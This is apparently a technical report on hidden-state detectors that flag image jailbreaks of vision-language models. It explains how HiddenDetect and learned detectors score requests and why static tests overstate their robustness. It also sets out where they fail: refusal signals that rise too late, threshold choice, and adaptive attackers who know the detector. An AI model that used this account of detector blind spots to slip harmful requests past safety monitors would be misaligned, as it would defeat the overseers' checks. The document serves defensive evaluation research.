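# Robustness of hidden-state jailbreak detectors for vision-language models against adaptive attacks

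## Image jailbreaks and the detectors that read hidden states

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. Images give attackers more options, because they can put part of the request in a picture or choose its pixels to make the model more likely to answer.

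Hidden-state detectors are a defence that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a request, scores how harmful the request appears, and blocks it if the score is too high. They can work because a jailbreak often changes the model's answer without removing every internal trace of the harm. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that attacked inputs generally scored between safe inputs and openly unsafe ones, and clearly above the safe ones. But nobody had designed those attacks to remove the trace, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to try.

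### From an image to the first word of an answer

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open family of vision-language models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced it, connected an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing conversational language model, Vicuna, through a single trained matrix. Later versions replaced the matrix with a small neural network. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this design, a strong encoder and a strong language model joined by a shallow projector, as the minimal template for vision-language models. Other designs feed the image into the language model differently, so findings about LLaVA may not apply to them.

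Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe how LLaVA 1.5 prepares an image and a question for its language model. Software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the projector converts each vector into a visual token, a vector of the length the language model takes as input. The model splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The visual and text tokens then form one sequence.

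From there the language model does the work. It is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position in the sequence:

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *f*(*i*, *l*)

Here *h*(*i*, *l*) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for position *i* after layer *l*. The term *a* is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and *f* is the contribution of a small network that works on each position separately. Attention in these models cannot use later positions, so only the last token position can draw on the whole image and the whole question, and the answer starts there. The model multiplies the final hidden state at that position by its unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the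 model picks the first output token. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

Information about what the image shows takes several layers to reach the last position. Neo and colleagues tested this on 100 images with questions about objects, by cutting the attention between the object's patches (with their immediate neighbours) and the last position. Doing this in the first ten layers did not make the answers worse, but doing it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 0.82 of its normal level. Naming an object is much simpler than judging a request, and 100 images is a small sample, but the result suggests why a detector that reads the last position would find little about the image in the earliest layers.

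### Reading a middle layer

Normally the unembedding matrix comes into play only once, after the last layer. The logit lens is the trick of applying it earlier. Take the hidden state *h* from any layer, multiply it by the unembedding matrix *U*, and the product *Uh* is again a list of logits over the vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the last step, which is the ordinary softmax:

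*p*(token *j*) = exp(logit *j*) / sum over all tokens *k* of exp(logit *k*)

The tokens with the highest probabilities are a rough translation of the hidden state into words. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the visual tokens covering a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA's hidden states at image positions shift towards the right words across the model's layers, even though the projector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary and LLaVA was never trained to predict visual tokens. In the best layer for each image (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), 23.7% of the positions covering an object decoded to the object's name. The share was 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from another family.

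Those numbers are modest partly because the logit lens reads image patches poorly. *LatentLens* (2026) shows that it returns word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens for them, while comparing the hidden state with those of words in real sentences gives accurate descriptions in every layer. The hidden state may therefore contain a concept that the logit lens misses. This matters for detectors such as HiddenDetect, which uses the lens at the last token position to look for words of refusal like "sorry". An image that removes those words from the lens's output may leave the information that the request is harmful in the hidden state, and a detector that reads the state differently might still find it.

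### Three kinds of image attack

*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts image jailbreaks into three kinds. In the first, the attacker puts the harmful text in the image. In the second, the attacker pairs an image related to the harmful topic with text that refers to the image. The third kind is the gradient-optimised image. A gradient measures how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the attacker uses it to adjust the pixels in small steps towards a chosen output. The finished image may look like noise or an ordinary photograph.

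Liang and colleagues distinguish more coarsely between manipulating the prompt, which usually needs no gradients, and using gradients to perturb the image. This distinction is more useful for studying adaptive attacks. Drawn text and topical pictures have to mean something to the model, which limits what an attacker can vary, but pixel values don't have this limit. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that images are continuous, so gradient methods apply to them directly, whereas text is discrete. An attacker who can tune an image to produce a harmful answer may also be able to tune it to avoid detection.

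The mix of attack images tested varies between detector papers. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used drawn text and topical images but no gradient-optimised ones. Gan and colleagues included one gradient-based method, and Liang and colleagues included two. A high average over a test set can therefore be very weak evidence of how well a detector handles the kind of image an adaptive attacker would be most likely to use.

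### Where the safeguards sit

A hidden-state detector reads some of the protected model's hidden states during a single pass of the image and question through the layers, and it can block the request before the first output token appears. On LLaVA, Gan and colleagues measured about one second per request for their detector, compared with twelve seconds for the model to write a full answer without detection. The defender needs access to the model's internals, so a company that has only API access to a model cannot add such a detector itself.

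An external guard is a separate model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, that classifies the request, the answer or both as safe or unsafe. If it runs before the protected model, it checks the same input as a hidden-state detector but uses its own weights. If it runs afterward, it checks the answer, which contains the harmful text if the jailbreak worked. No check on the input has that evidence, but the protected model has to write the answer first.

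To evade a hidden-state detector, an attacker must suppress the same computation that produces the answer, whereas evading an external guard means getting past a second network that plays no part in writing the answer.

### What the attacker knows

A static test uses attacks made without regard to the detector. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for text-only models, describes the attacker in such a test as someone who submits published jailbreaks without access to the detector and without optimising against it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade.

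NIST observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. An adaptive attacker can fall back on the published attacks, so the best adaptive attack succeeds at least as often as the best static one. Static tests can therefore expose a bad detector but can't show that a detector will withstand adaptive attacks.

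How far an attacker can adapt depends on access, and for a model with a detector attached it helps to separate three levels:

- The attacker has the weights of the model and the full details of the detector. This is white-box access to everything that the attack must pass. NIST justifies studying it as a test against the worst case.
- The attacker has the model's weights but not the detector's details. This is the likely position when a company builds a service on an open-weight model and keeps its safeguards private. The attacker may still guess the type of detector from the published literature.
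- The attacker can only send queries and look at what comes back. NIST separates attackers who see a system's numerical scores from those who see only its final decision. Someone using a chatbot is nearly always in the second position, and may not be able to tell a block by the detector from an ordinary refusal by the model.

### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To set the threshold, one usually chooses a target false positive rate, say 1%, runs the detector on a collection of harmless inputs, and places the threshold so that 1% of them score above it.

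Most papers report AUROC first, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and a deployed service can use only a few of them because the rest would block too many harmless requests. With a million harmless requests a day, even a 1% false positive rate means ten thousand are wrongly blocked.

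An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose a detector scores 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, and the scores fall into four bands:

| Score | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 970 |

The 30 harmless inputs with high scores might be innocent questions about violent subjects; Gan and colleagues found that a request to list key events of the Second World War could set off their detector. Ten attacks outscore all 1,000 harmless inputs and the other 90 outscore 970 of them, so the AUROC is (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 970) / 100,000, or 0.973. Despite this high AUROC, the detector catches only 10 of the 100 attacks if false alarms are limited to 1% of harmless inputs, because that allows only ten false alarms and the threshold has to fall among the 30 high-scoring harmless inputs. With a limit of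 3%, it would catch all 100.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with stored examples of safe and harmful prompts. Against one family of text attacks on Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks when false positives were limited to 5%. Against the same family on Llama 2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11% to 100%. With false positives limited to 1%, none of the study's four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model. Liang and colleagues report the same pattern for vision-language models. Most of the earlier methods they tested caught very few attacks at a 1% false positive rate, often close to none.

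The threshold also depends on which harmless inputs are used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues tuned MTK to allow 5% false positives on a clean set of instructions, but it then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. Anyone claiming that an attack "passed the detector" should therefore report the threshold and its false positive rate on realistic traffic.

Even a well-chosen detection rate is not enough to evaluate a detector against adaptive attacks, because an attack that evades the detector but gets a useless answer has failed. The relevant measure is the joint success rate, the share of harmful requests that both pass the detector and get a harmful answer. It can't be calculated from the separate rates of passing the detector and getting a harmful answer. For example, if an attacker makes one image for each of 100 harmful requests, 40 images might pass the detector and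 50 might get a harmful answer with the detector off. The joint success rate could be 40% if every image that passes also gets a harmful answer, or zero if evading the detector always spoils the answer.

Results also depend on what counts as a harmful answer, and automatic graders can mark too many answers as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that one such grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of giving real, usable help. Such overcounting inflates the joint success rate and makes a detector look easier to beat than it is.

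### The question in precise form

The harmful request, the vision-language model, and the detector are fixed, and the defender has already set the detector's threshold on harmless traffic. The set of images the attacker may use is also fixed. It might contain only slight alterations of a given photograph, or every file the service accepts. The wider set is the realistic one for a chatbot, since the attacker supplies the picture and usually has no human onlooker to fool.

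The question is whether there is an allowed image for which the detector's score stays below its threshold while the model gives the harmful answer. Whether an attacker with a given level of access can find such an image is a separate question. One successful attack shows that such an image exists, but a failed search may only mean that the search was weak.

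## How HiddenDetect scores a request

Whether an attacker can keep a detector's score below its threshold depends on what goes into the score. HiddenDetect (Jiang et al., ACL, July 2025) is a good detector to examine first because its formula is short and several other groups have tested it on their own data. It needs no training. The defender supplies a list of tokens associated with refusal and a dozen example prompts, and everything else comes from the protected model.

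### From refusal tokens to a score

To build the list of refusal tokens, Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful requests with images and picked out the tokens that appeared most often in its refusals. They then applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token position in each layer and added any of the five tokens with the highest logits that were related to refusal. They repeated this until they found few new tokens.

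The published list has 20 entries. Some are typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "shouldn", while others are words about harm, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy". The score therefore reflects both how close the model is to refusing and how strongly the hidden state is associated with dangerous subjects, so a harmless question about a crime could plausibly raise it.

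The refusal vector *r* has one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 if the token is on the list and 0 if it isn't. For a new request, HiddenDetect uses the logit lens again to get the logits *z*(*l*) at the last token position after each layer *l*. It then computes the cosine similarity between the logits and the refusal vector:

*F*(*l*) = *z*(*l*) · *r* / (‖*z*(*l*)‖ ‖*r*‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Because *r* is zero outside the list, the top of the fraction is the sum of the 20 refusal logits, and ‖*r*‖ is √20. Doubling every logit would leave *F*(*l*) unchanged, so *F*(*l*) depends on how large the refusal logits are compared with all the others. The cosine can rise even when "Sorry" is far from being the model's most likely next token.

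The next step is to decide which layers to use. Jiang and colleagues took six unsafe and six safe prompts, with four in each group containing an image and two containing only text. They averaged the cosines over each group and subtracted:

*F*′(*l*) = mean of *F*(*l*) over unsafe prompts − mean of *F*(*l*) over safe prompts

A layer with a large *F*′ separates the two groups well. In the models tested, *F*′ tended to grow through the middle layers and shrink again towards the end. The safety-aware layers run from *a*, the first layer whose *F*′ is greater than the final layer's, to *b*, the last such layer. If the *F*′ values in a seven-layer model were 0.00, 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the range would run from the third layer to the sixth.

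In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, the rule selects layers 16 to 29. The rule selects a layer only if its value exceeds the final layer's, so HiddenDetect never uses the final layer, which directly determines the model's first output token.

Twelve prompts is a small sample for choosing layers. At least three of the six unsafe prompts have the same format as attacks in the paper's test sets, so the choice isn't fully independent of the tests. Several of the unsafe images also contain drawn text, while the safe ones show things like fruit, sheep and a painting, so some of *F*′ could come from that difference rather than from harm.

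Finally, HiddenDetect adds up the cosines over the safety-aware layers with the trapezoid rule, which approximates the area under a curve by averaging each pair of neighbouring points:

score = ½[*F*(*a*) + *F*(*a* + 1)] + ½[*F*(*a* + 1) + *F*(*a* + 2)] + … + ½[*F*(*b* − 1) + *F*(*b*)]

The score equals the sum of the cosines minus half of the first and half of the last. HiddenDetect flags the request as unsafe if the score is above a threshold, which Jiang and colleagues leave for the user to set.

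### An example with five layers

Suppose a model has five safety-aware layers and the threshold is 0.60. Here are invented cosines for two harmful requests:

| Request | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

For request A, the averages of neighbouring layers are 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.80. For request B, they are 0.035, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.51. HiddenDetect flags A but not B, even though B's cosine in the fifth layer is three times A's.

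So the score depends on when the refusal signal rises as well as how high it gets. A signal that rises late adds to the score at fewer layers, and one that rises after the last safety-aware layer adds nothing.

The model may still refuse B after HiddenDetect lets it through. The model chooses its first output token from the final layer, so a request whose signal is still rising at the end of the range may well be refused, and the detector's miss then does no harm. A request is dangerous if its signal stays low throughout the range and never gets strong enough afterwards to make the model refuse. HiddenDetect can give both kinds of request the same score.

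### Images delay the signal

Request B is plausible, because Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks produce this kind of late signal. They compared four kinds of harmful query: direct requests in text, direct requests with a matching generated image, jailbreaks in text, and jailbreaks with a generated image. The direct requests had higher cosines at every layer. The text jailbreaks had lower cosines in the early and middle layers and peaked later, and the jailbreaks with images peaked later still. Attacks whose signal peaked later succeeded more often.

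The HiddenDetect paper's explanation is that the model has to combine the image with the text before it can tell what the user is asking for, much as it has to interpret an indirectly worded question. This fits Neo and colleagues' finding that information about the image takes several layers to reach the last token position.

But the evidence that the delay makes the attacks work is weaker. It is a correlation across a few kinds of query, and the jailbreaks made the refusal signal both later and smaller overall. Perhaps the smaller signal explains their success and the delay is a side effect. Separating the two effects would require changing the signal's timing while holding its strength fixed.

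Both changes lower HiddenDetect's score, and they occurred with attacks that were not designed to evade it. A request's score therefore depends on how the attacker presents it as well as on how harmful it is. An adaptive attacker would need to shift the score at least this much, but it is not yet known whether lowering it further would also degrade the model's answer.

### Static results and the choice of layers

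Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on three vision-language models and four sets of harmful requests. The AUROCs were:

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

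HiddenDetect outperformed all seven other methods in the same table on every set. The best of these, GradSafe, averaged 0.798 on LLaVA. It examines the model's gradients rather than its hidden states.

Half of each average comes from text-only attacks. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and many of the safe ones look harmful. FigTxt contains harmful instructions from the FigStep attack collection, presented as text, and 300 harmless queries. The image attacks in MM-SafetyBench use drawn text, generated pictures of the topic, or both. FigImg contains FigStep's pictures of drawn text. The harmless inputs for both image sets come from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures.

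HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench is less impressive than it looks, because it is fairly easy to tell a request for help with a crime from a question about what a picture shows. XSTest is a harder test because it includes harmless requests that mention dangerous things. On XSTest, HiddenDetect's AUROC with LLaVA was 0.868.

An ablation, which is a test that removes part of a method to see how much it contributes, shows how much depends on the choice of layers. Jiang and colleagues ran it with a plain sum in place of the trapezoid rule and with MM-Vet as the harmless set throughout:

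| Layers in the sum | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware layers only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the safety-aware layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

For FigImg's drawn text, the layers outside the range were no better than guessing, and adding them to the sum cut the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.640. Gan and colleagues think HiddenDetect makes little use of the information in early layers because the logit lens is noisy there. If an image suppressed the refusal signal in layers 16 to 29 of LLaVA, reading the remaining layers in the same way would probably not recover it.

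A plot of the hidden states helps explain why the final layer is a poor place to detect attacks. The logits for FigStep attacks and harmless MM-Vet questions were furthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many of the attacks were less aligned with the refusal vector than the harmless questions were.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that HiddenDetect assumes unsafe prompts consistently produce distinct patterns in the hidden states, and that some adversarial inputs may evade it. They do not report testing it against adaptive attacks.

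### Retests by other researchers

Three later papers tested HiddenDetect as a baseline for their own detectors. These researchers had some reason to want it to score poorly, just as Jiang and colleagues had reason to want it to score well. The retests are still valuable because they cover newer models and include gradient-optimised images.

Liang and colleagues ran five attacks against three models. On LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect did well against two sets of gradient-optimised images, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.931. Against MML, an attack that manipulates the prompt and the picture without gradients, its AUROC was 0.453, slightly worse than guessing. On Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect averaged 0.68 over the five attacks, while GradSafe averaged 0.95. In the original paper, HiddenDetect had beaten GradSafe on every model.

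Liang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same attacks and a different set of harmless inputs. HiddenDetect's average AUROC changed as follows:

| Model | Harmless inputs from SEED-Bench | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| CogVLM | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Both benchmarks consist of ordinary questions about images, but swapping one for the other changed the average by as much as 0.14, and the direction of the change differed between models. CogVLM's clear lead over LLaVA in the first column almost disappears in the second. Differences of a few hundredths between published AUROCs are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better, unless the detectors were tested on the same harmless inputs.

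In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test in which both the attacks and the harmless inputs included text-only prompts as well as images. HiddenDetect's AUROC was 90.1% on LLaVA-1.6, close to the original average, but 79.9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 75.9% on InternVL3, another open model. The safety-aware layers were 16 to 29 in LLaVA, 22 to 26 in Qwen2.5-VL and 18 to 24 in InternVL3. A defender therefore has to select the layers again for each model, and can't assume the detector will work as well as it does on LLaVA.

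Of the 900 attacks listed for this mixed test, 550 were text only and 200 used gradient-optimised images, so the AUROC of 90.1% mostly reflects performance on text. At the threshold used for the test, HiddenDetect caught 79.9% of the attacks on LLaVA and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL it wrongly flagged 37.3% of them, which would be too many for a public chatbot.

Hua and colleagues also ran a simpler test on LLaVA with attack collections that overlap with the original ones. The AUROC was 82.7% on MM-SafetyBench and 57.7% on FigStep, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 99.7% on MM-SafetyBench and 84.6% on FigStep's images. Part of the gap is probably because the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet v2 rather than the original MM-Vet. The same change lowered the AUROC on LLaVA for all five attacks in Liang and colleagues' test. But the drop on MM-SafetyBench is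 large, and differences in how the two groups prepared the prompts or implemented the detector could also matter.

### Catching attacks that have already worked

Gan and colleagues measured how many attacks HiddenDetect catches on LLaVA-1.5 when it may flag at most 5% of harmless inputs. They tested only attacks that had already jailbroken the model. HiddenDetect caught 33.5% of the attacks from JailBreakV (a varied collection), 55.2% from FigStep, and 34.0% from JAMLLM (which uses gradient-optimised images).

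These numbers look far worse than any of the AUROCs above, partly because the measure is different. AUROC is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. A detector that catches only 34% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate could in principle catch all of them at every higher rate, which would give it an AUROC as high as 0.05 × 0.34 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.967.

The measure can't explain the whole difference, though. Liang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.993 for one set of gradient-optimised images. Reversing the same calculation shows that HiddenDetect must have caught at least 86% of them at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 34% of Gan and colleagues' gradient-optimised images. The two groups used different attack methods, different versions of LLaVA and different harmless inputs. The harmless inputs alone could matter a lot. When Liang and colleagues' harmless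 inputs came from MM-Vet v2, the AUROC for the same images fell to 0.970, which guarantees a detection rate of only 40% at the same false positive rate. So no single figure describes how well HiddenDetect detects gradient-optimised images, even those that weren't optimised against it.

Testing only successful attacks also lowers the catch rate, because it leaves out the attacks that the model refuses by itself. Those presumably produce a strong refusal signal and are easy to catch. But not many attacks failed: Gan and colleagues report that 79.5% of JailBreakV attempts, 91.2% of FigStep attempts and 90.4% of JAMLLM attempts succeeded against LLaVA. Even if HiddenDetect had caught every failed attempt, it would have caught only about 47%, 59% and 40% of all attempts, respectively.

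Restricting the test to successful attacks has a useful side effect, because it makes it possible to estimate the joint success rate. Multiplying the share of attempts that jailbreak the model by the share of those that HiddenDetect misses gives the last column here:

| Attack set | Attempts that jailbreak LLaVA-1.5 | Successful attempts caught | Attempts that succeed and pass the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
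| JailBreakV | 79.5% | 33.5% | 53% |
| FigStep | 91.2% | 55.2% | 41% |
| JAMLLM | 90.4% | 34.0% | 60% |

If the successful attacks in the detection test were typical of all successful attempts, attackers unaware of HiddenDetect would get past both it and the model in an estimated 41% to 60% of attempts. An adaptive attacker would succeed at least as often against this model at this threshold.

LLaVA-1.5 was among the models on which HiddenDetect performed worst. On MiniGPT-4, HiddenDetect caught 77.5% of the JailBreakV attacks and 65.3% of the gradient-optimised attacks. On Janus-Pro, it caught between 41.5% and 62.4% of the attacks in each of the three sets, but on Qwen2-VL it caught only 36.3% of the gradient-optimised attacks.

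### What the false alarms cost

Because attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 5% means that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and HiddenDetect performs as it did on the gradient-optimised images for LLaVA-1.5. It would catch 34 of the attacks and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only about one flagged request in 148 would be an attack.

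The share of flagged requests that are attacks depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 1,000 attacks among the 100,000 requests, the same detector would catch 340 and raise 4,950 false alarms, so about one flagged request in 16 would be an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags many more harmless requests. At the rates Hua and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.6, the service would catch about 80 of 100 attacks and flag nearly 16,800 harmless requests.

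## Detectors that learn what to look for

HiddenDetect measures how strongly the hidden states point to refusal words, a signal its designers chose in advance. Four other detectors for vision-language models learn their signal from example inputs. They usually do much better than HiddenDetect in static tests, but their accuracy depends heavily on the examples. The four also measure different things, so an image that lowers one detector's score may leave another's unchanged.

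### Distances to harmless and malicious examples

Representational Contrastive Scoring, the method of Hua and colleagues, compares a request's hidden state with those of known harmless and known malicious inputs. The first step is to choose a layer. For this they used pairs of prompts with nearly identical wording, only one of which is harmful, so that differences between the hidden states would mostly reflect harm rather than topic or style. They ranked the layers by combining three measures of how well the two groups separate. One is the width of the gap that a flat boundary can leave between the groups, and another is how compact each group is compared with its distance from the other. The third is a ratio:

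*R*(*l*) = ‖*μ*(harmless) − *μ*(malicious)‖ / ½[*σ*(harmless) + *σ*(malicious)]

Here *μ* is a group's average hidden state at layer *l*, and *σ* is the average distance of the group's members from that average. Hua and colleagues report layers 14 to 16 for LLaVA-1.6 and layers 20 to 22 for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. In LLaVA, layers 14 and 15 come just before HiddenDetect's range of 16 to 29, and layer 16 is the first layer in it.

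The second step compresses the hidden state at the last token position. It contains thousands of numbers (4,096 is typical), and most of them have little to do with safety. A small neural network turns it into a vector *z* of 256 numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce two losses:

*L*(dataset) = sum over pairs from the same dataset of ‖*z*(*i*) − *z*(*j*)‖ + sum over pairs from different datasets of max(0, *m* − ‖*z*(*i*) − *z*(*j*)‖)

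*L*(separation) = max(0, *M* − ‖*μ*(harmless) − *μ*(malicious)‖)

The first loss pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets at least a distance *m* apart. The second pushes the centre of all harmless examples at least a distance *M* from the centre of all malicious ones, and has about five times the weight of the first.

The final step is the score, which comes in two forms. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) treats each training dataset as a cloud of points with an average *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The distance from a new request to the cloud is

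*D*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

A step in a direction where the cloud is narrow counts for more than an equal step where it is wide. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless cloud minus the distance to the nearest malicious cloud:

*s*(MCD) = min *D*(harmless datasets) − min *D*(malicious datasets)

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales all vectors to length 1 and compares the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and the 50th-nearest malicious training example:

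*s*(KCD) = ‖*z* − *z*(50th harmless)‖ − ‖*z* − *z*(50th malicious)‖

In both forms, a high score means that the request is closer to the malicious examples. Some invented distances show why the subtraction matters:

| Request | Distance to harmless | Distance to malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a medical scan | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Familiar kind of attack | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| New kind of attack | 9 | 12 | −3 |

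A detector that used only the distance to harmless inputs would rate the medical question as more suspicious than the familiar attack. Hua and colleagues found this problem in JailDAM, a detector that learns how CLIP represents harmless inputs and flags whatever differs. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when the test included unfamiliar harmless inputs such as medical images. Subtracting the distance to malicious examples corrects this ranking, but the new kind of attack in the table then passes at a threshold of zero. Likewise, in practice, both MCD and KCD failed to detect attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation when their training data contained no examples of such attacks.

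For their main test, Hua and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs and tested on the mixed set that gave HiddenDetect an AUROC of 0.901 on LLaVA. The test attacks included gradient-optimised images and FigStep's drawn text, and neither kind was in the training data. These are averages over 20 training runs, for the layer with the highest AUROC:

| Model | Form | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
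|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| InternVL3 | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3 | KCD | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |

The detection rates are high, but so are the false positive rates. Hua and colleagues say a defender could set a stricter threshold that keeps false positives under 1% and still catch most attacks, because the AUROC is so high. That doesn't follow, because a detector can have an AUROC of 0.99, higher than any in the table, and still catch no attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

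The results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. MCD's false positive rate on LLaVA averaged 15.2% but was 2.8% in the best run. Hua and colleagues suspect that 2,000 examples are too few to train a network with about a million parameters.

Their results partly contradict their conclusion that a detector needs the protected model's own hidden states. They base it on simple classifiers, which did poorly on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model. But JailDAM uses only CLIP, and when they gave it malicious examples as well as harmless ones, its AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 on the same test, slightly above HiddenDetect's on LLaVA. The protected model's hidden states gave the best results, but a good part of the signal is available without them.

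### Counting malicious neighbours

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, present a simpler detector that needs no trained projection. SALLIE also covers prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. It stores the hidden states of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, optionally compressed with a standard statistical method. For a new request, it finds the *k* stored examples most similar to the request's hidden state at each layer and calculates the share that are malicious:

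*p*(*l*) = (malicious examples among the *k* nearest at layer *l*) / *k*

SALLIE averages *p*(*l*) over a range of layers and flags the request if this score reaches the threshold. For example, if *k* is 5 and the range has three layers with five, four and three malicious neighbours, the shares are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8.

Azov and colleagues chose *k*, the compression, the layers and the threshold separately for each model and for text and images. They required at most 0.1% false positives on a validation set, and then tested on different data:

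| Model | Input | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 76.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 70.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 65.7% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 100% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 39.9% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 28.2% | 0% |

On Phi-3.5, the false positive rate for images was more than 100 times the limit that the threshold had met on the validation set.

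Thresholds also transfer badly between models. With settings shared across models and a threshold of 0.90, SALLIE caught only about a third of the visual attacks on Phi-3.5. Lowering only the threshold, to 0.68, raised this to 630 of 646, with no false alarms on 460 harmless images. The best thresholds for images ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across four models. Azov and colleagues did not use one of these models, Gemma-4, when choosing the shared settings. After they adjusted only the threshold for it, SALLIE caught 96% of the visual attacks on Gemma-4 and flagged 0.7% of the harmless images.

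Choosing a new threshold isn't always enough. With the shared settings, no threshold kept false positives within the limit for text on SmolVLM2. The best layers also varied. On Gemma-3, the search selected the first half of the network for text and the second half for images.

Detection rates differed widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the images in a set of prompt injections aimed at computer-using agents, but missed all 140 images in another set, which showed injected instructions as drawn text. On Phi-3.5, it caught every image in both sets. The test set included no gradient-optimised images, so even the perfect detection rate on Phi-3.5 doesn't show whether SALLIE can detect them.

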